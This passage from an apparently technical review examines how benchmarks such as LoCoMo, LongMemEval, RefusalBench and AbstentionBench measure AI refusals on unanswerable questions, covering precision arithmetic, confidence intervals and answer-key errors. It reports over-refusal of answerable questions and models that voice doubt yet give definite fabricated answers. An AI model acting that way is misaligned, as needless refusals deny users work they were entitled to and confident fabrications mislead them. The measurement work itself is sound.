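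| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two salaries | 94.3% | 7.6% | 47.2% |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives their sizes | 90.5% | 49.5% | 66.7% |

Models refused 94.3% of the questions that asked for the wrong level of detail, but they scored only 7.6% under the strict rule because they usually gave missing information as the reason. The stated reason may not matter much to a user who only needs to avoid a false answer.

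The last column is more worrying for memory systems, which usually read several passages at once. With multiple documents, refusals fell by more than half for missing information but only slightly for false premises. LongMemEval's abstention questions all contain false premises, so they may overstate how well a system would handle missing details. But the two versions of RefusalBench start from different questions and documents, so the number of documents may not explain the whole drop.

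Questions that require several facts can be even harder. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote questions from recent articles outside a document collection, sometimes combining these articles with documents inside it. GPT-4o gave acceptable responses to 24% of these questions, compared with 67% of simpler questions made by Peng and colleagues' method. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share was 23%, compared with 48% on the simpler questions, while GPT-5 scored 28% on both sets.

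The models already knew the answers to some of these supposedly unanswerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 39% of the simpler set and 19% of the harder one. This is less of a problem for memory tests because they ask about personal details, such as what a user paid for a blue bicycle, that models did not learn in training.

In some jobs, an approximate answer may be more useful than a refusal. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) considers operators of a large industrial system who ask about a fault that has no documented procedure. Accuracy dropped quickly on such questions, but the model could often adapt the procedure for a very similar fault, which gave the operator something to try first. A benchmark that accepts only refusals would count the adapted procedure as a failure. The operator would still need to know that it was adapted.

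### Whether better answers bring better refusals

*AbstentionBench* tested whether refusal improves by itself as models get better at answering, using 20 models and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Its six scenarios include questions with no known answer, questions about recent events and questions that leave out something essential. For example, a question might ask how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescribed dose is 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

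Refusal accuracy ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical one. Increasing the size of a Llama model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed its average refusal accuracy. Models that answered more accurately also refused more accurately on math problems that lacked key information, but they refused less accurately on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

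Training models to reason step by step made refusal worse. In the study, two reasoning models had refusal accuracy 24% lower on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and the drop appeared even on math and science questions. With more time to reason, one of the two, s1, became more accurate on answerable problems but generally refused unanswerable ones at the same rate or less often. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models partly recognize internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to say when it can't.

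Muhamed and colleagues also found that the abilities to answer and to refuse develop separately. Between 4 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen models' answer accuracy rose from 13.0% to 56.1%, but their refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer changed its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point, so extra reasoning is not always harmful. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses helped more, improving refusal at every size of the OLMo models tested.

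These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at both answering questions and refusing unanswerable ones. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than GPT-5.6 Sol without giving fewer right answers, although the test contained no unanswerable questions. Developers still can't infer refusal accuracy from answer accuracy, so they have to measure both.

### How often users ask for something the record lacks

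The makers of a benchmark decide what share of its questions are unanswerable. It is 22% in LoCoMo and 6% in LongMemEval, and HaluMem's boundary questions make up 24%. Refusal precision depends on that share. If *u* is the share of unanswerable questions, *r* the refusal accuracy and *o* the over-refusal rate, then

refusal precision = *r* × *u* / (*r* × *u* + *o* × (1 − *u*)).

The table applies this to a system with 90% refusal accuracy and 10% over-refusal, for every 10,000 questions.

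| Unanswerable questions | Correct refusals | Over-refusals | Fabrications on unanswerable questions | Refusal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 2,025 | 775 | 225 | 72% |
| 6% | 540 | 940 | 60 | 36% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 20 | 16% |

When 2% of questions are unanswerable, about five in six of the system's refusals are wrong. Users who notice this may stop believing it when it says it has no record. Compared with a system that never refuses, this one prevents 180 fabrications but needlessly refuses 980 questions. If it would otherwise have answered all 980 correctly, refusing is worthwhile only if a fabrication does at least 5.4 times as much harm as a needless refusal. At the benchmark's 22.5% unanswerable, refusing is worthwhile even if a fabrication does only 0.4 times as much harm. A system that is a good choice for the benchmark's mix of questions can therefore still be a poor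 choice for its users.

Good data on the share of users' questions that are unanswerable is hard to find. The closest figure comes from *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026), which describes a system that fills in application forms from a student's documents. In automated testing, the system flagged 15% to 20% of the form's questions as unanswerable, including any it flagged by mistake. If its error rates were the same as in the table, only about 6% to 12.5% would actually have been unanswerable.

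A form is also a poor model of a conversation. The people who write a form don't know which documents the student has uploaded, whereas people usually ask an assistant about things they think they have told it. This suggests that a smaller share of the questions put to memory systems are unanswerable, although people misremember what they have said and to whom.

A company could estimate the share of unanswerable questions for its own product by checking a random sample of questions against the full records, with the users' permission. If ten of 500 were unanswerable, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.1% to 3.6%. That would be precise enough to show that LoCoMo's 22% is too high for those users.

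### How much a small test can show

Refusal scores often rest on very few questions. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a proportion is Wilson's formula. For a score *p* on *n* questions, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

A system that correctly refuses 27 of LongMemEval's 30 abstention questions scores 90%, with a confidence interval of roughly 74% to 97%. A second system that refuses 24 has an interval of 63% to 90%, so the test can't show which is better. On LoCoMo, 401 correct refusals out of 446 is also 90%, with a much narrower interval of roughly 87% to 92%.

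Even the LoCoMo interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the questions as independent. The 446 questions come from ten conversations, and a system that confuses two speakers may fail many questions about them. If results from the same conversation had a modest correlation of 0.05, the 446 questions would carry about as much information as 140 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 84% to 94%. *Route to Remember* accounts for this correlation on HaluMem by resampling whole users instead of single questions.

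A perfect score on a small test can look more certain than it is. *Drawing on Memory* (Stern and Nadel, 2026) reports that its system correctly refused 19 of 19 questions, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. Stern and Nadel calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 19 results, and every sample was perfect because every result was a success. Wilson's formula gives 83% to 100%. Their comparison also includes a basic agent that refused all 20 unanswerable questions but answered none of the 80 answerable ones.

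*Beyond Top-K* (2026) included only five unanswerable questions. Two systems refused all five, which is compatible with a true refusal accuracy of 57%. One of them also refused eight answerable questions, and the paper sensibly calls it "simply a reticent system".

### Errors in the answer key

Errors in a benchmark's reference answers make its scores less accurate, however many questions it has. Penfield Labs audited LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions and found that 99 (6.4%) had reference answers with errors serious enough to affect scores. A perfect system would therefore score about 93.6%. *Mnemosyne* (2025) also reports finding wrong and incomplete reference answers in a manual review. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) mentions a few reports of label errors on LongMemEval's project page.

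Some of these errors affect how testers count refusals. One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation refers to the car only as "this beauty", with a picture caption that mentions a red sports car. The model appears only in the search term the dataset's makers used to find the picture. The system can't answer the question from what it receives, so a correct refusal counts as an over-refusal. Another 24 questions credit a statement to the wrong speaker, which makes them accidental versions of LoCoMo's adversarial questions.

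Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of the 446 adversarial questions. *ATANT v1.1* counted their empty answer fields, but an empty field shows only that the question's writers believed it had no answer. They could have been wrong if, for example, they credited Caroline with something Melanie did and didn't notice that Caroline did the same thing in another session. A system that found the answer would then lose the point.

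If the error rate matched the 7% that Rajpurkar and colleagues found in SQuAD 2.0, about 31 of the 446 questions would be answerable. At least 29 of the 444 refusals (99.55%) that *Synthius-Mem* reports would then be refusals of questions that had answers. To check, an annotator could read each conversation, which is about 16,600 tokens long, in an hour or two and then examine its 45 or so adversarial questions.

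Eight annotators reviewed 700 sessions of HaluMem's data and judged 95.7% of the items correct. They compared each item with its own dialogue, which can confirm that a fact is present. But validating a boundary question requires checking that no other session mentions the fact, and this comparison can't do that.

### Why testers construct questions, and how to do it better

Constructed unanswerable questions are easier to verify and collect than real ones. A tester who has removed a fact from the record knows that it is missing, but finding out whether a real question has an answer may mean reading years of private conversation. If 2% of real questions were unanswerable, a tester would have to check about 22,300 questions to find as many unanswerable ones as LoCoMo has.

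Muhamed and colleagues say they deliberately gave up some realism to isolate particular failures, and concede that their alterations may miss the messiness of real information. Their method can also produce new questions for each round of testing, so models can't simply memorize the old ones. Such tests are worth keeping even though they look artificial, but their scores should be interpreted more narrowly.

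Pairing each unanswerable question with an answerable twin addresses several of the criticisms. *AbstentionBench* does this for math and science by keeping the original problem and adding a copy without the background information. RefusalBench's low-intensity questions serve a similar purpose and show when a model is too cautious. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones.

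A tester can also keep the question unchanged and remove the evidence needed to answer it. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) did this for 400 questions from each of three datasets. The model refused 76.7% of the questions on average when its search relied partly on similar meaning, and 82.8% when the search used exact words and logical conditions. Wrong answers fell from 12.8% to 8.3%. The paper suggests that repeated failures of an exact search are a clearer sign of missing evidence, while a search by meaning may still return related passages. In the remaining cases, roughly one in ten, the model answered correctly without the evidence.

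The same method would suit memory systems. With a user's consent, a tester could take a question the user had asked, find the session that answers it, and ask the question twice, first with the full record and then with that session removed. The system should answer the first time and refuse the second. Because the wording is identical, it gives no clue to which response is right. The tester would have to search the other sessions for repeats of the fact and rebuild the memory store from the shortened record, since an old summary might still contain it. A correct answer after the deletion would usually mean that a copy of the fact had survived.

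Deleting a session doesn't make a question misleading in the way LoCoMo's adversarial questions are. A good test would therefore include both kinds of pair and report the results for each separately. It would still need a hand-checked sample of users' questions to show how often each kind comes up.
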